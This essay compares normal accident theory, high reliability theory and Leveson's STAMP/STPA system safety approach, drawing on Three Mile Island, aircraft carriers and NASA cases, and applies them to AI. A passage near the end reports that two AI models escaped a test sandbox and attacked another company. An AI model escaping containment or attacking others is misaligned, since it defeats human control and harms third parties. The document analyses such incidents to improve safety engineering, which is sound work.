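# System safety engineering as an alternative to normal accident and high reliability theories, and its application to AI

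## The dispute over whether accidents in complex technology can be avoided

Sociologists have argued over whether people can run nuclear plants, chemical works and similar technology for decades without a disaster. Normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, holds that in some technologies serious accidents will happen however hard people try to prevent them. High reliability theory, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, holds that well-run organizations can avoid them. System safety engineers joined this argument late. They design and run a whole system, including its machines, operators and surrounding organizations, so that it stays out of dangerous states. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues rejected both theories' answers.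 They argued that risk depends on a particular system's design features and its technical and social uncertainties, so accidents are neither inevitable nor impossible in any industry as a whole. Researchers have since applied system safety engineering to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system around an advanced AI model as well as testing the model.

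### Perrow's argument from Three Mile Island

Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes how the accident began with a trivial fault. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal and set off a false signal, which stopped two pumps in the loop that carries heat away from the reactor's own coolant. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that might have alerted the operators. Heat and pressure built up, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to release the pressure. The valve then stuck open, although a control room light indicated that it had closed. All this took thirteen seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and about a third of the coolant escaped.

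The operators now had two readings that made no sense together. Pressure in the core was falling, yet the pressurizer, a tank that cushions changes in pressure, was filling up. No instrument measured the water level in the core. The operators had learned in training to fear a completely full pressurizer, which can lead to burst pipes, so they cut back the emergency water that was keeping the core covered, and more than half of the core melted.

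Many investigators blamed the operators for the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow replied that cutting back the water looks like an error only to someone who already knows that coolant is escaping, and the operators had to decide before anyone could know that. He attributed their predicament to two properties of the plant.

Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to interact in ways that nobody planned or can readily understand. It grows when parts are close together, when one component serves several others, and when operators must infer the state of the machinery from indirect signs. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, so a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a stoppage in the middle has only predictable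 effects near the end.

The other is tight coupling, which means that parts depend strongly on each other, so a change in one quickly affects others. A tightly coupled process allows little delay and offers few substitutes when something breaks. In the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other manufacturers' designs.

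Perrow's conclusion applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when it fails the cause is easy to see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the physics department can keep running while it finds a replacement for a missing lecturer. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, Perrow charts industries by these two measures and places nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear weapons high on both. In such systems, small failures combine into something the operators do not recognize, and the damage spreads before they can work out what is happening. They settle on a familiar explanation and discount the readings that contradict it. Training helps little, because instructors rehearse accidents with one main cause, and the possible combinations of several causes are nearly limitless.

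In Perrow's view, adding safety equipment does not solve this problem, because each device is another part that can fail or mislead. The light that misled the operators was itself a safety improvement, added after an earlier failure of the same valve. It showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. During the accident so many alarms sounded that the operators had to switch some off. Procedures can also backfire. After the accident the manufacturer told operators to keep the emergency water running. Months later that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer returned to something close to its earlier instruction.

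This account is weakest in its claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had seen a valve stick in the same way and had also cut back the water. The reactor escaped damage because it was running at about nine percent of capacity. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo about the incident, which passed between departments for nineteen months, until after Three Mile Island. Perrow reported all this in detail. He argued that such warnings stand out only afterwards, because utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and no one could tell which of them mattered. His point about the volume of warnings is fair, but a better way of sorting them might still have prevented this accident.

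Perrow also doubted that any organization could distribute authority in the way a complex, tightly coupled system requires. Such a system needs central control, because responses must be fast and only those at the top can see the whole system, but it also needs decentralized control, because the people nearest the machinery are the ones who can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He concluded that if such a system could also kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

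Perrow's thesis is narrower than is often assumed. He called an accident "normal" if it was inherent in the system, even if it was very rare. He distinguished these system accidents from the far more common accidents caused by the failure of a component, which he thought preventable. He counted Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill among the preventable accidents, so even by his own account the best-known disasters of the 1980s are not evidence that accidents are inevitable.

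### The high reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began with organizations that seemed bound to fail but had not. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), they acknowledged that the idea of "normal" accidents seemed well grounded in theory and experience, but pointed to three exceptions: the management of Pacific Gas & Electric's power grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

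The carriers were the hardest case. Aircraft take off and land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs, and many of the crew are about twenty years old. Almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. The researchers expected this turnover to be a weakness but came to see it as a strength, because nearly everyone aboard is always teaching or learning a job, and newcomers keep questioning old procedures. They also found that rank matters less on the flight deck than it does on the organization chart. Even the most junior sailor there must stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and is not punished if the alarm is false. This bears directly on Perrow's problem of authority, because the Navy drills everyone in common procedures and goals and can then leave urgent decisions to whoever is closest.

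One episode suggests that the practices themselves reduced risk. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to crew and equipment rise. However, this evidence comes from a single ship and rests on the observers' own judgment.

Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley group early on, worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld in 1999 to summarize the findings as five hallmarks of a high reliability organization, which runs a hazardous technology for long periods with very few accidents. Its members are preoccupied with failure, and treat a near miss as evidence about the health of the whole system. They are reluctant to simplify. According to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way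 in which it could fail. They are sensitive to operations, which means that someone always has a detailed picture of what is happening now. They are committed to resilience, and practise improvising when a plan breaks down. The fifth hallmark was at first "underspecification of structures" and later became deference to expertise, which means that in an emergency, decisions move to the person who knows most, whatever that person's rank. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick and his coauthors thought these habits affected both of Perrow's variables, because people who practise them understand more of the complexity and loosen a process's coupling by interrupting it.

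Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, concedes that most high reliability research begins by picking organizations that already seem reliable. Such studies can show what successful organizations do, but not whether failed organizations did the same, so they cannot establish that the hallmarks of high reliability prevent accidents. Roberts also notes that researchers still disagree about what counts as a high reliability organization.

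### One record, two readings

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to settle the dispute by testing both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. He uncovered incidents that official histories had left out. During the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings led pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under nuclear attack. On another occasion, an unstable pilot deliberately turned on the two arming switches for his plane's nuclear bombs. Sagan also examined the 1968 crash of a bomber near Thule, Greenland. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* records that the bomber was carrying four nuclear bombs and that the wreck contaminated the area with plutonium. No bomb produced a nuclear explosion, and the next day the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air.

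Sagan concluded that high reliability theory did badly on this evidence. He found that organizations had often failed to learn from accidents because groups within them had interests to protect. Leveson and colleagues point out that the same incidents can support the opposite conclusion. There has never been an accidental nuclear detonation, so the near misses might show how well the arsenal is protected against accidents. The crash at Thule set off no nuclear explosion, and the government changed its practice within a day. Counting incidents cannot decide between these interpretations, since both theories predict many small failures and few catastrophes. It would help to know whether a safeguard designed for the purpose prevented a catastrophe in each incident, or whether luck did.

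Engineers distinguish losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable, such as death, injury or poisoned land. A hazard is a state of the system that, in the worst surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the severity of its consequences. A bomb armed without authorization on an aircraft is a hazard, and deaths from its explosion would be a loss. In an example Perrow gives from the chemical industry, a cloud of explosive vapour drifted over a Florida suburb but caused no loss, because it was night and there was no traffic to supply a spark. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, none of which met the other conditions for a catastrophe. Such an industry looks safe when judged by its losses but not when judged by its hazards.

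### Both theories reach AI

In the short note *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applies high reliability theory to AI. He argues that because a human organization deploys every AI system, the people and the AI must function together as one high reliability organization in high-risk uses. In his view, the AI should watch for anomalies and near misses, combine several different models so that one model's error does less damage, and detect when a problem exceeds its abilities so that it can pass the problem to the right person.

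Dietterich also proposes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot reach high reliability. He gives the example of face recognition in South Wales, where police caught 234 wanted people over 15 deployments but had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. Staff with time to check each alarm could cope with that error rate, but an officer with a body camera facing someone believed to be armed could not. Perrow also wanted some technologies kept out of use, but he judged them by their structure, while Dietterich considers what the organization can manage.

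Dietterich suggests that AI should monitor the human team for complacency or overconfidence, with the power to halt operations. Perrow's objection to safety devices applies to this monitor, which is another part that can fail in ways its users do not understand. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that engineers add to keep computer systems running. The agents can handle more situations than simpler automation, but they make the system harder for people to reason about when it reaches a state the agents cannot handle.

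Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, use both theories. They expect that giving AI a larger role will make systems harder for operators to understand and so cause more normal accidents. To reconcile this with the high reliability findings, they adopt an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that the two theories describe different times in an organization's life. At first, training and culture keep a hazardous system under control. Then people find quicker ways to work and depart from the written procedure, which the organizational scholar Scott Snook called practical drift. Nothing goes wrong until an emergency requires every part to coordinate closely again. By then the parts can no longer do so, and a normal accident follows.

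Drift is a plausible mechanism, and it gives managers something to look for, but it is less convincing as a way to reconcile the two theories. Williams and Yampolskiy note that a defender of high reliability theory would say the organization had stopped being a high reliability organization by the time of the accident. If defenders can always give that reply, no accident can count against the theory.

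Both outlooks have current versions. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term to the episode. By his definition, the term fits only if several failures interacted in a way that nobody foresaw. A sandbox that was simply too weak would be a component failure, and preventable. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) likewise expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and argues for resilience. On the optimistic side, the closest recent counterpart is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, where "normal" means ordinary.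 They foresee that people and organizations will keep control of advanced AI, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of people's work.

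## Why Leveson and colleagues reject both theories

Perrow and the Berkeley researchers argued mostly by example, but aviation seemed to support both Perrow, because planes crashed, and the Berkeley researchers, because crashes had long been declining. Leveson and colleagues, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one at Purdue University, thought more examples would not settle the debate because neither side had defined its terms carefully. They objected above all that both sides confused reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification says, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and it is a property of the whole system, not of its parts.

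### Industries and designs

Perrow's chart gives each industry a single position for complexity and coupling. Leveson and colleagues object that both depend on a system's design, which varies within an industry. A nuclear reaction may be tightly coupled by nature, but engineers decide how closely the parts of the plant around it depend on each other. Leveson and colleagues suspect that Perrow generalized from the United States, where political decisions had led to one basic reactor design. They also say that he classed space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs.

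Perrow had seen part of this problem. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. The chart would then be circular, because air traffic control would be rated loosely coupled for having few accidents, and its loose coupling would be used to explain why it had few. He said someone should test the scheme on other systems, with more rigorous concepts.

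Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, likewise finds the concepts so badly defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. Leveson and colleagues would classify systems by their engineered features, and they distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as in time and through shared data. But they don't measure any of these in a real system, so their own judgments about what is loosely coupled also rest on description.

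Their other complaint about the chart is that it covers only the likelihood of an accident, while risk also depends on how severe the accident could be. Perrow noticed that bakeries transform materials, as dangerous chemical plants do, and attributed their safety to their linear processes. Leveson and colleagues answer that even a bakery with a thoroughly non-linear process would not destroy a town, because it does not handle enough energy or poison. Two systems' risks can be compared only if their hazards are similar. This is a fair criticism of the chart but not of Perrow's policy, which already took the scale of the possible harm into account.

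### What the accident record can prove

Leveson and colleagues say that accident rates contradict Perrow's theory that complexity and tight coupling cause accidents. Commercial aviation has both, yet its accident rate is very low, and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which Perrow placed relatively low on his chart of complexity and coupling, has always been dangerous. They add that he ranked manufacturing lowest although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. This last example is wrong because Perrow charted chemical plants separately, among the complex, tightly coupled systems.

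Perrow's defenders can reply that he was not predicting accident rates. Psych Safety's summary of *Normal Accidents* notes that he did not use "normal" to mean frequent. A mine roof that collapses for one obvious reason is outside his theory. But this reply also limits what the theory can explain. Hopkins objects that it covers only a very small category of accidents, and in *Issues in safety science* even concludes that it fails to explain any real accident.

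The record of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 percent every year. The probability of 60 years without one would be 0.99^60, or about 55 percent, and the probability of at least one in a century would be 63 percent. Sixty years without a detonation are evidence against a much higher risk, since at 5 percent a year the chance of such a record would be below 5 percent. But they cannot show whether good protection or luck has prevented a detonation, and Sagan's near misses have the same problem. Leveson gives a reason to distrust this kind of evidence in *Safety-III*, a later paper about health care. She argues that when losses do not occur, people believe the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed.

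Aviation is better evidence, because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and even a small risk per flight would soon cause accidents. Its record shows that a system Perrow considered complex and tightly coupled can have very few accidents. System accidents could still happen in aviation, so the record does not refute his claim that they are inevitable. But inevitability alone does not justify his policy. Whether society should give up a technology depends partly on whether a catastrophe is likely once in ten years or once in ten thousand, and the chart does not include that estimate.

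### Redundancy and its alternatives

Perrow also argued that attempts to make a complex system safer add parts, which create new ways to fail. Leveson and colleagues agree with him about redundancy, which means duplicating a part or check so that a spare can take over. The space shuttle Challenger had two O-rings, or rubber seals, at each joint of its booster rockets. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed. The first seal failed, which led the second to fail too.

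*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), a working paper that covers much of the same ground, adds more cases. An airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the O-rings off the oil plugs of every engine. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

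But redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and Leveson and colleagues rank it among the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or decouple parts so that problems don't spread between them. They can fit an interlock, which prevents a dangerous combination of conditions, for example by cutting the power when someone opens the door to high-voltage equipment. They can shape connectors so that the wrong two don't fit together, as aircraft builders do with wiring. Leveson recommends the same for the tubes that carry drugs, oxygen and food to hospital patients. An interlock adds a part that can fail, but harmless materials and incompatible connectors remove a danger without making the system harder to understand.

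Dulac and colleagues also deny that safety requires foreseeing every accident. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing all the ways the ship might sink.

They go too far in saying that redundancy is the only engineering solution Perrow considered, since he also proposed making some systems more linear and more loosely coupled. They acknowledge that his two variables suggest how to build safer systems. The remaining dispute is over how much capability and efficiency safer designs would sacrifice, because engineers choose complex, tightly coupled designs that often do more and work more efficiently. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they offer no figures. Where they are wrong about a particular technology, society still faces Perrow's choice between accepting the risk and giving up the technology.

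### Why air traffic control and aircraft carriers are safe

High reliability researchers answered Perrow by pointing to complex, tightly coupled systems that rarely had accidents. Leveson and colleagues reply that the systems these researchers studied were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. They divided the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, and strictly limited how one sector hands an aircraft to the next. They also reserved different airspace for different kinds of flight and spaced aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime also have slack, because they can delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere.

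This argument weakens the case made by Perrow's opponents, but it equally supports his own theory, which predicts that loosely coupled systems will have good records. Dulac and colleagues say that these cases seem to support him. Aircraft carriers are also harder to classify than Leveson and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that the decision to abort a landing must be made too quickly to go up the chain of command. A single landing is therefore tightly coupled in time, even if the day's flying as a whole is not.

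They also object that studying only successful organizations cannot show what made them succeed. Roberts, a founder of high reliability research, concedes this. Dulac and colleagues add that her early definition excludes almost no organization. She counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. A plant that could fail at any second has more than 80,000 chances to fail each day, so it could have an accident every day and still qualify.

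The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier writes in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011) that the Berkeley group never meant to draw a representative sample. It chose organizations that already met strict criteria, in fields where society tolerates no failure, and it did not set out to give recommendations. This answers the charge of careless sampling, but it does not help a hospital or refinery decide which of the aircraft carriers' practices to copy. Bourrier also reports that the high reliability label has since become a marketing term.

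Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the practices would work elsewhere, because the organizations studied had unusually stable technology. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that members of these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Air traffic control had barely changed in 30 years, and aircraft carriers had changed slowly over nearly 75 years. The largest innovation on carriers was jet aircraft.

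Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the space shuttle, which had some 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or leave it dependent on a backup, and which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among them. Bourrier notes that the Berkeley group never considered NASA a high reliability organization. The shuttle therefore does not refute the group's findings, but it shows how much hazardous technology they do not cover. Schulman (2021), one of the high reliability researchers, accepts a version of this limit. He uses the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that uncertainty may make reliability the wrong standard in some fields.

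### Competing goals and local decisions

The organizations in these studies also had few reasons to compromise on safety. Air traffic control exists to keep aircraft apart, and a carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Most organizations have a purpose other than safety and are under pressure to pursue it. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the deadline for completing the International Space Station, while its managers still said that safety came first. A carrier at war also has competing goals, although Dulac and colleagues could find no statistics comparing accident rates in war and peace.

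Leveson and colleagues accept one clear exception, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which puts safety before everything else. It succeeds partly because it covers only the watertightness of submarine hulls and the systems needed to recover from flooding. A flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission, so safety and the mission seldom conflict. The Navy also has no competitors and cannot go bankrupt.

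The authors report that the Navy lost no submarine through a lack of hull integrity in the SUBSAFE program's first 45 years. This claim is too strong, because USS Scorpion sank in 1968, five years after the program began, and the cause is still disputed. Scorpion had not received full SUBSAFE certification, so it is safer to say that the Navy has lost no certified submarine at sea.

High reliability theorists also want the people closest to the work to make decisions in an emergency. Leveson and colleagues ask whether those people know enough about the rest of the system. On an aircraft carrier they usually do. The most junior sailor is allowed to abort a landing but not to order one, and aborting is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic.

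At a busy airport, a pilot who sees a hazard on the runway and breaks off the landing, a manoeuvre called a go-around, may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot is right to avoid the hazard and has no way of seeing the other aircraft. Leveson and colleagues mention recent near misses of this kind. Pilots still need the authority to go around, so the people who can change the procedures or the runway layout have to fix the problem.

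This shows that local authority works when someone has already designed the system so that the local choice is safe, or when the person choosing has information about the whole system. The common drills that Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts saw on the carriers partly meet this condition.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues object to both theories on the grounds that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. A chemical plant may meet its production targets every day while poisoning its neighbours. A plant that nobody builds harms no one but produces nothing. Leveson later gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but is safe to fire only in the desert.

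NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, shows how reliable parts can produce an accident. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals in the sensors meant to detect the ground. Engineers knew the legs produced this noise, so it was not a fault. The programmers had been told that a signal from these sensors meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software, as specified, shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. This is the most probable explanation, but it is unconfirmed because the spacecraft sent back no data from its descent. If it is correct, a second computer running the same software would also have shut down the engines. The mistake was in the design, because nobody had considered how the legs and the software would interact.

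Leveson and colleagues use the Zeebrugge ferry disaster to extend the point to organizations. In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen traced the accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers, schedules and operation. Each decision could look correct to the people who made it, who did not know how it would combine with the others.

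The ferry is a less clear example than the lander, because the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, which is a failure by any ordinary definition. Rasmussen's analysis explains why his lapse was enough to sink the ship, but it does not show that every part worked.

The lander accident counts against Perrow's assumption that accidents begin with failures. He could call the designers' oversight a failure, but more dependable parts would not have prevented it. But the accident fits his idea of interactive complexity well, since two parts interacted in a way nobody had planned. Leveson and colleagues themselves expect such accidents to become more likely as interactive complexity grows.

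The distinction between reliability and safety is a bigger problem for high reliability theory, because its advocates speak of a "culture of reliability". The operators at Three Mile Island behaved reliably in the engineering sense, because they followed their training, but the core melted. In other accidents, operators have prevented a loss by ignoring the prescribed procedure. High reliability researchers praise these operators as reliable, whereas Dulac and colleagues call their behaviour unreliable but safe.

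Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Bourrier reports that Rochlin worried early on about the label "high reliability" and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Rochlin said the group was judging how well people managed a difficult technology, not measuring them against a fixed standard. On that account, the researchers had not made the engineering mistake themselves, but their term encouraged others to make it.

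### How far the rejection goes

Leveson and colleagues say Perrow contributed substantially by identifying complexity and coupling, and they credit both schools with drawing attention to organizations. They ask for a "three-way conversation" with engineers. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the blog Understanding Society, Leveson addresses the same features of system accidents as Perrow, but with more confidence.

 

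The two older schools disagree about whether they are rivals. Bourrier recounts that in 1994 La Porte denied that the theories competed and described his group's research as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow rejected the connection and suspected La Porte's group at Berkeley of growing too close to the organizations they studied. He also rejected a later attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the theories by assigning them to different periods in an organization's life. He replied that complexity and coupling do not depend on time, and that normal accidents will happen whether or not people follow high reliability practices. On one point he is closer to Leveson than to the Berkeley group, since he and Leveson both treat coupling as a feature of the system's design.

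Leveson has since criticized high reliability theory more harshly. In *Safety-III* she writes that organizations that followed its principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. She adds that organizations with low accident rates use system safety engineering. Both claims have the weakness that she and her coauthors found in the carrier studies, because selected cases of disaster under the theory and success under her own methods cannot show that either approach caused the result.

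Leveson's disagreement with Perrow is more conditional. Dulac and colleagues say that his pessimism is correct if accidents are only chains of failures, each causing the next. On that view, engineers can make parts more reliable, add spares or put barriers between failures, but every barrier is another part that can fail. Their argument that accidents are not inevitable therefore depends on a different account of how accidents happen, and on whether engineers can use it to find dangerous interactions before they cause a loss.

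## Safety as a control problem, and STPA applied to AI systems

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes losses to inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. A safety constraint is a condition that a system's behaviour must satisfy to avoid a hazardous state. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and a public water supply must not carry contaminated water to homes. A broken part is only one reason a constraint may go unenforced.

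Leveson describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every control unchanged if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after a catalyst had been added to the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. As with the Mars Polar Lander, every component met its specification, so a search for a failed part would find nothing. An investigator using STAMP would look for the missing constraint, which is that cooling must keep pace with the reaction whatever else is wrong in the plant.

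### Commands, feedback and process models

The control structure is the hierarchy of people, organizations and machines that enforce safety constraints through commands and feedback. In a regulated industry such as aviation, the legislature passes laws, regulators write rules, managers set policies and budgets, and pilots and automatic controllers operate the aircraft. Feedback goes back up the hierarchy as sensor readings, incident reports and risk assessments. Leveson and colleagues draw two linked hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. For example, a manufacturer has to tell airlines what quality of maintenance it assumed in its safety analysis, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft perform.

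*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses "control" broadly, to include engineering devices such as interlocks, but also maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts, culture and self-interest. Control does not imply obedience in this sense, since air traffic controllers can instruct pilots, but pilots may refuse an instruction that would endanger the flight.

This breadth allows engineers to analyse organizations and machines together, but it also makes STAMP, like high reliability theory, hard to refute. If law, culture and self-interest all count as controls, an investigator can afterwards attribute any accident to inadequate control. The fair test of STAMP is therefore whether it helps engineers find hazards they would otherwise have missed.

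A controller, whether human or automatic, needs a process model, which is its picture of the state of the thing it controls. Many accidents happen because that picture is wrong. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that the switches sensing weight on its wheels did not activate. The automatic system's process model therefore did not register the landing, and the system would not deploy the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft on the runway. The pilots' process model was also wrong, because they assumed the reversers would deploy as usual. They increased engine power to stop sooner, and the aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

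Missing feedback can also cause less serious problems. At the University of Graz in Austria, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Leveson and Thomas recommend correcting the simulator's software, since stronger pedals would treat only the symptom.

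### Drift and the cost of haste

Control structures also change over time. Before the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had stopped refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. No single decision made the plant dangerous. A maintenance worker then left out a disk while washing pipes, and the leak followed. Leveson argues that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have triggered an accident. Nobody can test that claim, but a similar, less serious leak the year before lends it some support.

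This resembles the practical drift that Snook described, but Leveson is more hopeful about managing it. Following Rasmussen, she argues that people drift because they look for cheaper and faster ways to work. Since the drift has a direction, managers may be able to predict it and set limits.

Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, simulated schedule pressure in NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. They built the model with input from 44 NASA employees. When work in the simulation falls behind, managers apply pressure equal to K × (planned progress − measured progress), and the researchers varied K from 0 to 10. Aggressive enforcement of the schedule changed completion time by less than 2 percent but badly harmed safety. Overworked staff made more mistakes, and correcting them used up most of the time gained. Giving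 safety work a high priority from the start reduced costs, because designers had less to redo.

The safety result is weaker than it sounds. The simulation's safety score combines the share of hazard analyses that designers used, the quality of those analyses, and the share of designs that met their safety requirements, but it does not estimate accidents. The researchers also assumed that schedule pressure lowers the quality of safety analysis, so a lower score was almost bound to follow. The schedule result is more informative, although it depends on how much rework they assumed burnout causes. They advised readers to pay more attention to the general pattern than to the exact numbers.

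### STPA in four steps

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the forward-looking hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Engineers can begin it before they have a detailed design, when changes are still cheap. The example below, which is an illustration and not a real analysis, concerns an AI agent that schedules meetings and sends email for a user. It closely resembles one that Doshi, Hong and colleagues published in January 2026.

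The first step of STPA is to define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts ask stakeholders which losses they want to prevent. One loss is the disclosure of the user's private medical information. The corresponding hazard is that somebody can read this information without the user's permission. The hazard can occur without the loss, for example if the agent emails the information to a colleague who deletes the email unread. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the information must be readable only by people who have the user's permission. An agent that never sent anything would satisfy this constraint, so a full analysis would also include losses such as a missed meeting.

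**Step 2: model the control structure.** The user gives the agent instructions and permissions, and the agent reports what it has done and asks for confirmation. The agent commands the calendar and email services, which return appointments, contact details and sharing settings. Above the user, an employer may decide which tools the agent can use, and the agent's developer decides how to train and update it. Drawing this structure as a diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that has to make a decision without the feedback it needs.

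**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action occurs when a controller gives a command, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong duration, and this leads to a hazard. Every command in the example can lead to the hazard from step 1.

| How the command is unsafe | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent does not mark a new clinic appointment as private when colleagues can open the calendar. |
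| Given | The agent emails details of the clinic appointment to a colleague who does not have permission to know them. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent shares the calendar with a colleague before marking the clinic appointments as private. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent leaves a temporary assistant's access to the full calendar open after the assistant has left. |

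The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, such as granting access, and not to commands like sending an email. Each entry names the circumstances that make the command unsafe, because the same command may be what the user wants in other circumstances, such as sending appointment details to their doctor. Analysts then turn each entry into a rule for the controller, for example that the agent must mark clinic appointments as private before it shares the calendar.

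Leveson and Thomas say that the four types provably cover every way a command can be unsafe, but analysts still have to identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.

**Step 4: identify loss scenarios.** The analysts ask why the controller might give an unsafe command. Its hardware could fail, another controller could give it misleading input, its decision-making could be flawed, or its process model could be wrong. Flawed decision-making is especially hard to examine in an AI agent, because the agent learned much of its behaviour from data and no engineer wrote it down.

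Suppose a clinic appointment clashes with a work meeting, and the user asks the agent to move the meeting. The user shares the calendar with Bob, a colleague, who is allowed to see when the user is busy but not the details of appointments. The calendar service reports that the calendar is shared with Bob, but not what he is allowed to see. The agent wrongly infers that he can see the details, so it emails him a new time and explains that the user will be at the clinic. The calendar and email services have both worked as specified. The designers could fix this by having the calendar service report exactly what Bob is allowed to see, or by requiring the user's approval before any medical detail goes into an email.

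Analysts also look for ways a safe command could go wrong after it is issued. For example, the agent might correctly address a message to the user's doctor, but an old forwarding rule sends a copy to the user's whole team. Leveson and Thomas say that to include security, analysts need only add the question of how an adversary could cause or exploit each flaw.

### Applications to AI

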